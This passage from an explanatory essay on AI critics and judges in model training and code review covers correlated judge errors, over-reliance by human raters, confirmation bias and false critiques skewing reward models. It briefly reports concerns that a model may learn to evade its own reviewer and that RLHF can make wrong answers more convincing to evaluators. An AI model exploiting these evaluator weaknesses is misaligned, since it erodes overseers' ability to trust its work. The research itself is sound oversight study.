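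If the meta-verifier keeps rejecting a true fault, the fault can therefore drop out of the critique and the flawed proof can become a training example of a correct one. Shao and colleagues rely on repeated sampling to catch real faults, and they argue that confirming a fault is easier than finding it. Repeated sampling should help with faults that the verifier explains well in at least some attempts, but less with faults that the model consistently misunderstands. They say quality checks showed good agreement between the automatic labels and expert judgment, but they give no figure.

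Competitions provide better evidence. Mathematicians graded the system's best proofs for the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest, and found 11 of the 12 problems completely solved and the other solved with minor errors. The proofs for the 11 fully solved problems had each passed all 64 checks for faults. In contest mathematics, passing many checks seems to be a sign that a proof is correct, but these results don't measure how many true faults the meta-verifier dismissed during training.

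### Voting among repeated reviews

Running the same critic several times and keeping only the problems it reports more than once is simpler than training a separate checker. The launch version of Bugbot, a code reviewer from the AI coding company Cursor, worked this way. *Building a better Bugbot* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that Bugbot made eight passes over the same code change, with its parts in different orders. It dropped any bug that only one pass had found, then sent the rest to a validator model to catch false positives.

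This rule discards many subtle bugs. Suppose each pass has a 20% chance of finding a certain bug, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of eight passes finds it is 83%, but the chance that at least two do is only 50%. If the bug is easy enough that each pass has a 60% chance of finding it, at least two passes find it 99% of the time. The real bugs that the rule discards are therefore mostly the ones that repeated passes were supposed to help find. The rule also keeps an invented bug if the model misreads the code the same way each time, and changing the order of the code won't necessarily prevent that.

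Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, recommends a separate validator that can't file findings of its own. One advantage is that the validator can't replace a rejected claim with a new one that nobody has checked. But it also can't add problems the critic missed, so it can improve precision but not recall.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A checker is most useful when it doesn't make the same mistakes as the critic. If both models make the same mistake about how a software library works, the checker will confirm the critic's false alarm. If neither can analyze a subtle bug correctly, the critic is unlikely to report it, and the checker will probably dismiss it if another reviewer does.

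*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes by comparing the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures.

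Random choice is a generous baseline, since some wrong options would tempt any reader with partial knowledge. The finding about accuracy is more worrying for critique, because the critic is usually a strong model, and a developer who wants a good checker will choose a strong model too.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models as judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set in which the better response is known. They were right 92% of the time on average. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean that they erred independently, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

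This correlation greatly reduces the value of a second opinion. If two judges are each wrong with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, then the chance that one is wrong when the other is wrong is

p + ρ(1 − p)

If each judge is wrong 8% of the time (p = 0.08) and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.56, the second judge would also be wrong in about 60% of the cases the first gets wrong. It would therefore correct about 40% of the first judge's errors, compared with 92% if their errors were independent.

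Adding judges helps less than it would if they were independent. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group of n is worth with the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between judges. The three leading models were worth about 1.4 independent judges. A separate group of ten, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21 and was worth about 3.5.

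The 0.56 figure may be somewhat too high. When a test set's label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the judges appear to share an error. If 3% of the labels were wrong, they could account for more than a third of an 8% error rate. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected the correlation among the small models, but those models make many more errors of their own, so the test is weak evidence about the most accurate judges.

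Using a weaker but different checker is a partial remedy. Errors by leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. A mixed group of eleven judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time on RewardBench, slightly below the three leading models' 93.3%. On a set of safety comparisons, where the leading models scored only 68.0%, the mixed group did better, at 71.3%. Independence seems to help more when the strongest available judge is not very accurate.

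Even a different type of judge may not make independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with judges called decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort. The study cannot establish whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading, or conventions that the human raters followed but never wrote down. In the last case, some of the shared errors would be reasonable readings of an incomplete rubric.

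These experiments had models answer questions, compare responses or apply rubrics. A direct test would give a checker critiques whose claims are known to be true or false, and measure how often it approves false claims from a related critic. The results so far make it unsafe to assume that the critic's and checker's errors are independent, but they don't show how much those errors overlap for critiques.

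OpenAI faces this issue in its own code review. Trębacz and colleagues say that its coding system, Codex, uses the same underlying model to write and review code. Authors revised their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by Codex, and after 53% of its comments on code written by people. When the researchers cut the reviewer's thinking budget, its ability to find known bugs also fell faster on Codex's code than on people's. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code, but acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect and that they have no clean measure of whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks. Shared blind spots could explain the gap, but so could differences in the tasks or in how carefully people handle comments on code they didn't write.

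### Demanding evidence that runs

A second model's judgment is still only an opinion, but for some claims a critic can supply a test that anyone can run. To confirm CriticGPT's criticism of "startswith", a critic could create a file in "/safedir_old", pass its path to the function, and show that the function opens it. To confirm the criticism about the discarded authentication tag, it could alter an encrypted message and show that the program decrypts it without an error. A trainer could see the result of either test without knowing much about file paths or encryption.

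*CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) describes an early critic built around this idea. It examines statistical models, such as an equation that predicts the level of radon, a radioactive gas, in houses. A language model reads the equation's code and a description of the data, then suggests ways the equation might fail to fit the data. It writes each suggestion as a short Python function that computes a number from a dataset, such as the difference in spread between readings from basements and those from other floors.

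A program then generates many artificial datasets from the statistical model and computes that number for each of them and for the real data. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets whose number is at least as large as the real data's. If 500 out of 1,000 are at least as large, the real data look typical of the model and the critique has no support. If only 2 are, the model probably fails to capture something.

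A critic that tries enough functions will eventually find an unusual number by chance, so Li and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of functions. With 24 functions and a threshold of 0.01, a critique passes only if its original p-value is about 0.0004 or lower.

In one experiment, the critic received an equation for radon levels that left out the floor where each reading was taken, along with data that included two irrelevant columns. The language model proposed twenty critiques, and five passed the test. Four were correct that radon varied by floor. The fifth was correct that the equation failed to reproduce the range of radon levels, but it didn't identify the missing floor as the cause. A language-model critic without the test tended to recommend general expansions of the equation, and a model that followed its advice often added the irrelevant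 columns too.

Li and colleagues also ran the critic on artificial data generated by the model under review, so any discrepancy it reported would be false. The false-positive rate closely followed the threshold they had chosen. The developer can therefore set the rate of false alarms in advance, regardless of how careful the language model is, which is an advantage over using a reward model or a second opinion.

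The guarantee covers only the number, not the explanation that comes with it. The critique about the range of radon levels passed the test, but it led the revising model to add columns indiscriminately. The test also discards real discrepancies that are too small to stand out in the available data, and the correction causes it to discard more of them as the critic suggests more functions. Li and colleagues' p-value detects only unusually large numbers, so it would miss a discrepancy that makes a function's result unusually small. Their critic had no access to the data or the predictions, and it sometimes missed obvious problems, such as a model that predicted negative values for a quantity that was never negative. Some serious problems, such as a sample that doesn't represent the population, may leave no trace in the data.

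Runnable evidence for code has similar limits. A test shows what a program does, but someone still has to decide what it should do. A critic that misunderstands a function's purpose can write a test that a correct function fails. A successful demonstration also doesn't show that a fault matters. For example, Anthropic's scanner reported many ordinary bugs to curl as vulnerabilities.

Strictly requiring a failing test also removes real problems that are hard to reproduce, such as faults that appear only under heavy load, on particular hardware or with unlucky timing. It also removes design faults that will cause trouble only when somebody changes the code. *Aletheia* (2026), which studies how to train models to judge code, notes that runnable programs with tests are scarce even for programming competitions. Automatic test generators often leave parts of a program unchecked, and specifying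 what an open-ended task should produce is inherently difficult. There may be no test to run on an essay or a piece of legal advice.

Running code can still improve a critic even when it isn't required before reporting a problem. When Trębacz and colleagues let GPT-5 see the whole code repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. CriticGPT's search could improve one only by worsening the other. Because the researchers gave GPT-5 both abilities together, we can't tell how much each contributed. In January 2026, Kaplan listed letting Bugbot run code to verify its own reports as one of Cursor's next steps.

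### Why deployed reviewers say less

Companies that sell code review have generally chosen precision over recall. Trębacz and colleagues explain that people bypass a tool that is slow or noisy, and a tool that nobody uses catches nothing. They want to report a finding only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

C_saved is the loss that a true finding would prevent, C_verification is the effort of checking the claim, and C_false alarm is the extra damage if the claim is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that missing a real bug would waste an hour, checking takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty minutes. The finding is worth reporting if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being correct. If missing the bug would waste ten hours, the threshold falls to about 5%.

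Under OpenAI's formula, the right level of precision depends on how serious the problem is. A reviewer that uses the same confidence threshold for every problem will either annoy people with minor doubts or fail to report unlikely problems that would be disastrous if real. The formula also treats each report separately, although ten false alarms in a morning probably damage trust more than ten times as much as one.

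Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite priority for automatic checks that help train a code-writing model. Those checks should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that makes them oversensitive. This makes sense if false alarms affect all the model's attempts about equally, because the better attempts still score higher. It makes less sense if a harmless feature of an attempt triggers the alarms. Chen and colleagues found that longer accounts of an assistant's work made some reviewing models reject more of it, and a model trained against such a reviewer could learn to explain less. Trębacz and colleagues also warn of "overly cautious or stylised outputs" if a model adapts too closely to its checker. Oversensitivity is also risky when a model uses the critique to revise its work, as DeepSeek's proof writer does, because an invented fault can lead it to change something correct.

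The developers' self-reported figures in this table suggest that their reviewers are reasonably precise, but each company counts something different.

| Code reviewer | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex reviewer | Comments after which the author changed the code | 52.7% |
| Cursor's Bugbot, July 2025 | Reported bugs resolved before the change was merged | 52% |
| Cursor's Bugbot, January 2026 | The same | Over 70% |
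| Anthropic's Code Review | Findings that engineers marked as incorrect | Under 1% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which describes a team of agents that search for bugs and then check each other's findings to remove false positives. The figure misses bad comments that engineers ignore without marking them as wrong, so it doesn't show that 99% of the findings were right. The checking is also expensive. Anthropic says a review takes about twenty minutes and generally costs $15 to $25.

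Cursor uses a language model to decide whether the author resolved a bug, and Kaplan says spot checks with authors confirmed nearly all of its decisions. *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, a later Cursor post by Zhao, puts Bugbot's resolution rate at 78% and those of five competitors between 31% and 63%, with Codex at 45%. Zhao treats unresolved reports as false positives, but authors sometimes leave real bugs for later and sometimes change harmless code to satisfy a reviewer. The comparison also covers only public repositories, and Cursor is ranking its own product.

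A tool's resolution rate can rise simply because it reports less, but Bugbot's reports per review also rose over the same period, from 0.4 to 0.7. It was finding more bugs that people fixed, not just withholding doubtful claims. Cursor also found that a tool can be too cautious. When it replaced the fixed sequence of passes with an agent that decides where to look, the agent reported too little, so Cursor rewrote its instructions to encourage it to flag potential issues.

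DoorDash, a delivery company whose reviewer also favours precision, warns that acceptance rates and thumbs-up feedback can make a reviewer look more useful than it is. The company tests its reviewer by replaying past code changes and checking whether the findings are real and worth acting on. OpenAI measures recall on issues that people have already confirmed. Neither test can count bugs that nobody has found. Developers could estimate how many real problems their filters discard by having people check a random sample of the discarded claims, but OpenAI, Cursor and Anthropic give no such figure in these posts.

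## How a wrong critique changes the evaluator's judgment

No filter removes every false claim, so the reader has to catch the rest. McAleese and colleagues found that trainers who edited CriticGPT's critiques deleted some of its comments but often kept others word for word. The edited critiques still contained invented problems and nitpicks more often than critiques by people working alone.

Trainers therefore seem to have caught some of the false claims and passed others on. For training, though, the verdict on the answer is what matters, so the relevant figure is how often trainers misjudge an answer after reading a false claim when they would otherwise have judged it correctly. OpenAI has acknowledged such mistakes, but neither its announcement of CriticGPT nor the research paper gives a rate.

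Most of the relevant experiments gave people an assistant whose overall verdict was sometimes wrong, which is a slightly different problem from an invented flaw. An invented flaw always counts against the answer, whereas a wrong verdict can also favor a bad one. In a critique like CriticGPT's, the invented flaw is also attached to a specific passage that the reader can check. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people treat a fallible assistant than of how they treat a false criticism.

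### A fact-checking assistant that is often wrong

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which people recruited online judged whether single sentences from answers by Google's chat model, Gemini, were accurate. They could research each sentence online. The paper gives the example "These elements act as fertilizers for algae," from an answer about why some lakes are green. For each of 1,918 sentences, the researchers used the majority verdict of three raters specially trained in fact-checking as the reference.

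The assistant was a version of Gemini trained to split a sentence into separate claims, search the web, pick out quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. It was run 50 times on each sentence, and the most common verdict became its answer. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that answer. Across all the sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a person working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better.

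Those 280 sentences are well suited to testing for over-reliance, which is doing worse with an assistant than without it when the assistant is wrong. Ten separate groups of about 72 people each rated a set of sentences that included these 280. One group worked without the assistant, and each of the others saw a different selection of its output. The table gives the share of correct verdicts for four of the groups.

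| What the raters saw | Where the assistant was right | Where it was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposing cases | no significant change | no significant change | 64.9% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.)

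Quoted evidence helped people where the assistant was right and did no harm where it was wrong. When raters also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict, they did better still where it was right, but much worse where it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy, at 69.8%, was not significantly different from that of people working alone, even though the full display changed many verdicts in both directions. Similar gains and losses could have cancelled out on hard competition problems, where CriticGPT had no significant effect.

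Jain and colleagues told raters several times that the assistant could mislead them, and labelled its verdict as a prediction that could be wrong. In a follow-up, they offered to double raters' hourly pay if at least 80% of their verdicts were correct. Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences the assistant got wrong.

It is less clear which part of the display causes the harm. A verdict shown with reasoning or a confidence score caused statistically significant over-reliance. A wrong verdict shown alone lowered accuracy, but not significantly. Jain and colleagues conclude that people tend to over-rely on a verdict when it comes with something else. At least one of the results they count as non-significant narrowly missed the usual threshold, so a verdict alone may well mislead people too.

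A critique is more like the display with reasoning and a verdict than the one with evidence alone. CriticGPT's comment on "startswith" gives a verdict, that the check is insecure, and the reasons for it. A critic that gave only evidence would show the trainer that the function opens a file in "/safedir_old" and leave the verdict to the trainer. The DeepMind results suggest that this would mislead people less. But Jain and colleagues tested facts that people could look up, and some criticisms, such as a complaint about an argument's structure, have no evidence separate from the reasoning.

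The last row of the table shows a simple form of debate, where two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. Each rater saw two full outputs from the assistant, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate, and neither side replied to the other. This prevented over-reliance, but raters also gained nothing where the assistant was right. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the material because it was twice as long as the next longest display. The assistant also wasn't trained to argue both sides, so the result is weak evidence about debate in general.

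### When help does more good than harm

Whether an assistant improves verdicts overall depends on how often it is right, how much it helps then, and how much it hurts otherwise. Suppose it is right in a share p of cases. Let G be the gain in people's accuracy in those cases and L the loss in the others. Then assistance changes overall accuracy by

p × G − (1 − p) × L

and this is positive only if

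p > L / (G + L)

If evaluators gain 15 points when the assistant is right and lose 20 when it is wrong, it has to be right more than 57% of the time to help overall. In the DeepMind study, showing the reasoning and verdict together produced a gain of about 15 points and a loss of about 16 or 17, so the break-even point was about 53%. The assistant was right in 60.5% of cases, which is why people who saw this display did slightly better than people working alone. Showing only the evidence caused no measured loss, so that display would be worth using however often the assistant was wrong, as long as its errors stayed as harmless as they were in this study.

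The same rule applies to a critic's alarms. When a tenth of the answers are flawed, only about 31% of the alarms from the hypothetical critic discussed earlier are right. Reading those alarms improves trainers' verdicts only if a true alarm helps at least 2.25 times as much as a false one hurts. This could happen if trainers almost never notice the flaws by themselves, which makes true alarms more helpful, or if they can easily check false alarms, which makes those less harmful. But a critic that helped people when half the answers were flawed could start to do harm as the answers improve, because a larger share of its alarms would be false.

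The break-even point also depends on the rater's own skill. A rater who would have judged a sentence correctly anyway gains nothing from a correct verdict but can be misled by a wrong one. Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice at fact-checking. Without help, these raters now judged 74.1% of the 280 difficult sentences correctly. Quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the fullest display, which added reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Because the assistant and the sentences had not changed, the break-even point of the fullest display must have risen above 60.5% for these raters. Practice is the likely reason, but the researchers did not assign it at random, and the raters who kept coming back may have been better from the start.

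If this holds for critiques, a critic tested on inexperienced raters could harm the work of experienced ones. The trainers in the CriticGPT study were not novices, but McAleese and colleagues do not report how the effect of a critique varied with a trainer's skill.

If an assistant's accuracy is well above the break-even point, involving a person may not help. Over the full set of sentences, people with help from the DeepMind assistant did better than people alone, but no better than the assistant alone. The researchers therefore accepted the assistant's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and had people judge only the rest. This raised accuracy over the full set from the assistant's 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people also had the quoted evidence.

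Some of the last increase may be due to practice, since the researchers let people from the earlier experiments take part again. They also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured its success. With the more practised raters, dividing the work gave 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence, so nearly all the benefit came from choosing which cases people judged. This method needs an assistant that is less confident when it is likely to be wrong, but one of the reviewing models that Chen and colleagues tested was as confident in its false rejections as in its correct acceptances.

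### People who check and become more confident

An evaluator who distrusts a critique can investigate it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found that investigating gives people less protection from a wrong answer than one might hope.

In their Study 1, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Without help, they were right 55% of the time, not much better than guessing. They then questioned an OpenAI chat model, knowing that it was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

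After the conversations, people were right 71% of the time, clearly better than when they worked alone. But simply copying the model's answers would have scored 75%, which is significantly higher. The break-even rule doesn't detect this shortfall because it compares assisted people only with unassisted people, not with the assistant.

Each of the 192 participants faced one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and only 72 got that question right. Recchia and colleagues found that in 20 of those 72 cases, the model happened to argue for the correct answer in the conversation. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from separate replies, or did both. A trainer who reads a fixed critique can't question it in this way. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent,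 or one that is good at deceiving.

In Study 2, participants had more time and could use the web. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects over several weeks. One question asked which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." For each question, participants estimated how likely each option was to be correct, first on their own, then after reading an answer and explanation by GPT-4, and finally after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew it made mistakes.

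Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. This also happened among participants who could earn an extra $15 for each of 45 questions they got right. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that people may have become more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it.

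This could easily happen with a false criticism, because much of it may be true. A trainer who looks into CriticGPT's complaint about the name "Crypto" will find that the older, insecure library it mentions does exist, and may then accept that the program has a bug, which doesn't follow. The research in Study 2 was still of some use, because people moved further towards GPT-4's answer when it was right than when it was wrong.

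Half of the participants in Study 2 also received questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 74% for the others. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. An assistant that has misunderstood a subject is probably not good at suggesting questions that would reveal its mistake.

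Ten other people answered the questions using only web searches, without seeing any model's answer, and they too were right 73% of the time. But their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 to 6 for the people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. Anyone who copied all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%. Seeing those answers seems to have pulled people who were weak at research up towards that figure and strong ones down. Ten people are too few to be sure, and the researchers recruited them separately instead of assigning them at random.

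A tiny trial of peer review shows a similar narrowing. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people each rated the same machine-learning paper after reading the same AI-written critique, and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original conference ratings had been 3, 6, 6 and 8. The researchers suggest that the raters may have anchored, meaning they stayed close to the first opinion they encountered. One submission proves little, but the concern is reasonable. Developers often collect several ratings of the same answer so that individual mistakes cancel out. If every rater reads the same critique, they may all make the same mistake, in which case four ratings carry little more information than one.

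### Showing people both sides

Study 1 included a possible remedy. Half of the participants read two model-written arguments before their conversation, one for each answer. They were significantly more accurate than the others on the questions that the model got wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly (73% with the arguments, 69% without). Participants who read the arguments also gave probabilities that fitted the outcomes slightly less well, probably because they trusted the model less when it was right, as it usually was.

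*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result. People judged whether an AI's answers were correct, and exactly half of them were. The researchers defined false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. People accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. Explanations that only supported the answer led to very high false trust. People who saw both the merits and demerits of an answer had the lowest false trust, and the number of answers they accepted was closest to the number that were correct.

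Together with DeepMind's debate condition, these experiments suggest that opposing arguments make people follow the assistant less. This improves their accuracy most when half of the assistant's answers are wrong, and may help little or do harm when three-quarters are right. Developers could ask the critic to write the best defence of each passage it criticises. That would probably protect some sound answers from false criticisms, but it would also give trainers reasons to dismiss valid ones and make every critique longer.

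### Reviews of code and writing

Experiments on code review come closer to CriticGPT's task. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review short programs with planted faults. The developers had an average of 11 years of programming experience. Each reviewed one program alone, another starting from a review by ChatGPT, and a third starting from a review that named every planted fault. The researchers had written this last review themselves, had ChatGPT reword it, and presented it as machine-generated.

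The developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT reported. ChatGPT may have been mostly right, or the developers may have trusted it too much. It is hard to tell which, because the researchers did not plant false criticisms. There is some reason to suspect too much trust, since *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often reject correct code and warns that they can justify wrong decisions persuasively. The developers did not accept the comments unchecked, though. They saved no time even when the review was perfect because, as Tufano and colleagues explain, they had to interpret each comment and check it against the code.

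In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers who started from a review mostly looked at the lines it mentioned, while those working alone commented on a much wider range of places in the code. Developers with ChatGPT's help found more minor issues, but no more severe ones. These results suggest that a critic that misses a bug can leave the reader worse off, because a reader who would have found the bug alone may never look at that part of the code. An invented problem could do the same harm even if the reader correctly rejects it, because checking it takes attention away from real faults elsewhere. However, the experiment did not find that developers with ChatGPT's help caught fewer severe faults, so if this harm occurred, something else offset it.

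*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon et al., 2025) reports that developers reviewing code at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred to get the model's review at the start instead of asking for help when they wanted it, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Reviewers can prefer a tool that misleads them, so this result doesn't show whether the model's reviews led to better decisions.

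Programmers are also poor at recognising false statements about code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code stating something that should be true when the program reaches it. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time but incorrect ones only 49%, about the same as guessing. They were about equally confident in both kinds of judgment, so asking trainers how sure they are might not reveal which false claims they have accepted.

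These assertions are more like the claims in a critique than a verdict on a whole answer is, because each is a specific claim about a piece of code. Unlike criticisms, though, they describe what the code does without claiming that anything is wrong with it. People may be more sceptical of criticisms than of descriptions, or they may believe criticisms more readily because missing a bug seems worse than investigating a false one.

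In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students received flawed suggestions from a language model for their research proposals, and some had to justify in writing why they accepted or rejected each one. Many students who accepted flawed suggestions gave only a vague endorsement, and some repeated the suggestion's own rationale. One suggestion relied on a theory that the model had fabricated or misrepresented. In one group of 24 rejections of that suggestion, 18 were for other reasons, with no sign that the student had noticed the fabrication. Those students made the right decision, but they might have accepted the same fabrication in a suggestion that suited their proposal better. Counting how often people reject false claims can therefore overstate how well they detect them. Students did better with a suggestion that contained a faulty inference, and most of those who rejected it identified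 the error.

None of these experiments directly tests the effect of invented flaws, which would require taking answers known to be sound, attaching specific false criticisms to some of them, and counting how many verdicts change. Jain and colleagues, Recchia and colleagues, and *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* test wrong verdicts on factual questions. Kaufman tests false descriptions of code. Tufano and colleagues gave people real critiques but did not control whether any of the criticisms were false. The students' suggestions contained planted flaws, but they were proposals for improving a text, and nobody had to decide whether the text was correct.

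*EduPanel* (2026) has the closest design. Twelve experts rated teaching videos on ten qualities, first alone and then with scores from an AI. The researchers had replaced 26 of the AI's scores with false ones that differed from the originals by at least two points, and 17 of these were too harsh. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had changed some of its scores. The researchers made sure that an expert could detect each error by watching the video. But a low score is much less persuasive than a quoted passage with a plausible explanation, so experts' reactions to these scores are an uncertain guide to how they would react to a written critique. A similar experiment with written critiques would be a good way to measure mislabelling.

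### When the evaluator is a model

Model evaluators can be misled too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that a plausible explanation could lead models that judge answers about images to accept wrong answers. The researchers tried five changes to the instructions on ten judges. Telling the judge to decide conservatively increased the rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and having it answer the question itself first increased rejection by 13%.

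Conservative instructions raised one model's rate of correct rejections by 22.7 percentage points and lowered another's by 1.0, so a developer would have to test each judge separately. These instructions might also be the wrong remedy for a false critique, because a judge that requires strong evidence before accepting an answer may be more likely to accept a criticism of it. It seems safer to have the judge first work out its own answer, which it can compare with both the given answer and the critique, but this only works on questions the judge can answer.

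Persuasive text can also have the opposite effect. In Chen and colleagues' restaurant tasks, reassuring accounts of an assistant's work made some models reject sound recommendations more often. The direction of the effect may depend on the task and the instructions.

### How wrong labels change the reward

In RLHF, a typical reward model assigns each answer a number and predicts that answer A will beat answer B with probability

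P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. If evaluators prefer A in a share P of comparisons, the model therefore learns a difference in reward of ln(P / (1 − P)). When P is above one half the difference is positive, and training moves the chat model towards answers like A. When P is below one half, training moves it away from them.

Suppose that evaluators who see no misleading critiques would prefer answer A 80% of the time, and that false critiques flip 10% of the verdicts at random. A now wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of comparisons. The difference in reward shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05, but A is still ahead. Random errors can't reverse the preference unless they flip more than half of the verdicts. They mainly increase the amount of data needed. In this example, a developer would need nearly twice as many comparisons to be equally sure that A is better.

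Errors that always favour the same side are more dangerous. Suppose now that A is a sound but unusual answer, which careful evaluators would prefer 60% of the time. The critic regularly and wrongly flags its unusual feature as a bug, and evaluators who believe the critic overturn 30% of A's wins. A then wins 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of comparisons. The difference in reward goes from +0.41 to −0.32, and training now teaches the chat model to avoid the better answer. Collecting more comparisons would only make the reward model's estimate of this wrong preference more precise.

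If evaluators would otherwise prefer A in a share P of comparisons, the preference reverses once they overturn more than 1 − 1/(2P) of A's wins. That threshold is about 17% when P is 60% and 37.5% when P is 80%. Overturning 30% of A's wins is therefore more than enough to reverse a 60% preference. The same preference would reverse if the critic raised its false objection in somewhat more than a third of the comparisons that A should win and evaluators believed it half the time. Assuming they would believe half of the false claims is not absurd, since Kaufman's programmers misjudged about half of the incorrect assertions. But none of these studies measured either rate for critiques.

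The encryption program that CriticGPT reviewed shows how such a bias might arise. If a critic objects every time a program imports "Crypto", and trainers can't tell that the objection is unfounded, correct programs that use the name will lose comparisons they should win. The chat model would learn to write "Cryptodome" instead, which is harmless. With other invented problems, it might learn to leave out a necessary check or avoid the best method.

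Average label accuracy might not reveal this. A critic could raise the share of correct labels from 75% to 80% while reversing the preference in one kind of task that makes up a twentieth of the data. The reward model would then be wrong about every task of that kind, even though average label accuracy had improved. To find the problem, a developer would have to measure how often critiques overturn correct verdicts for each kind of answer.

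In 2024, Wen and colleagues showed that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing to evaluators who have only a few minutes to judge them. Later experiments make it less likely that more time or better incentives would solve the problem. Recchia and colleagues' participants became more confident in wrong answers after about twenty minutes of research, and Jain and colleagues' raters over-relied on wrong verdicts even when accuracy would have doubled their pay. These experiments did not compare a model before and after RLHF, so they do not test Wen and colleagues' main result.

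A false critique can make people reject right answers, rather than accept wrong ones, and training then favours answers the critic doesn't object to. If the developer also trains the critic on people's rankings of its critiques, as OpenAI did, the critic can learn which false objections people believe while the chat model learns to avoid answers that draw those objections.

McAleese and colleagues knew that critics could introduce consistent new biases into the labels even while removing some human ones. But they did not test whether labels made with CriticGPT's help produce a better chat model, and they note that few long-term studies of such tools in real use follow both the trainers' productivity and the quality of the final model.

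## Errors spread across many parts of an answer

When a critic invents a problem, the trainer can at least inspect the passage it quotes. With some real errors, no single passage looks wrong. These are dispersed errors, which show only when someone reads several parts of an answer together. There are at least four kinds:

- Two distant passages conflict. A paper's abstract claims a 2.5-fold speed-up, but its results table shows 2.25.
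- A needed part is missing. A doctor's note prescribes penicillin and leaves out the allergy that the patient mentioned.
- Small errors add up. A billing program rounds every charge up to the next cent, which costs the customer half a cent on average, or about $50 over 10,000 charges.
- The overall plan is wrong, but the answer carries it out correctly. Asked whether tutoring raises exam marks, an answer compares pupils who signed up with pupils who didn't, and its statistics are flawless. Keener pupils may have signed up, so the comparison can't settle the question.

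A critic has to quote two passages to report a conflict, and it can't quote a missing part. If it reports only one of several rounding errors, it will seem to be nitpicking. It has to compare the whole answer with the question to recognise a wrong plan.

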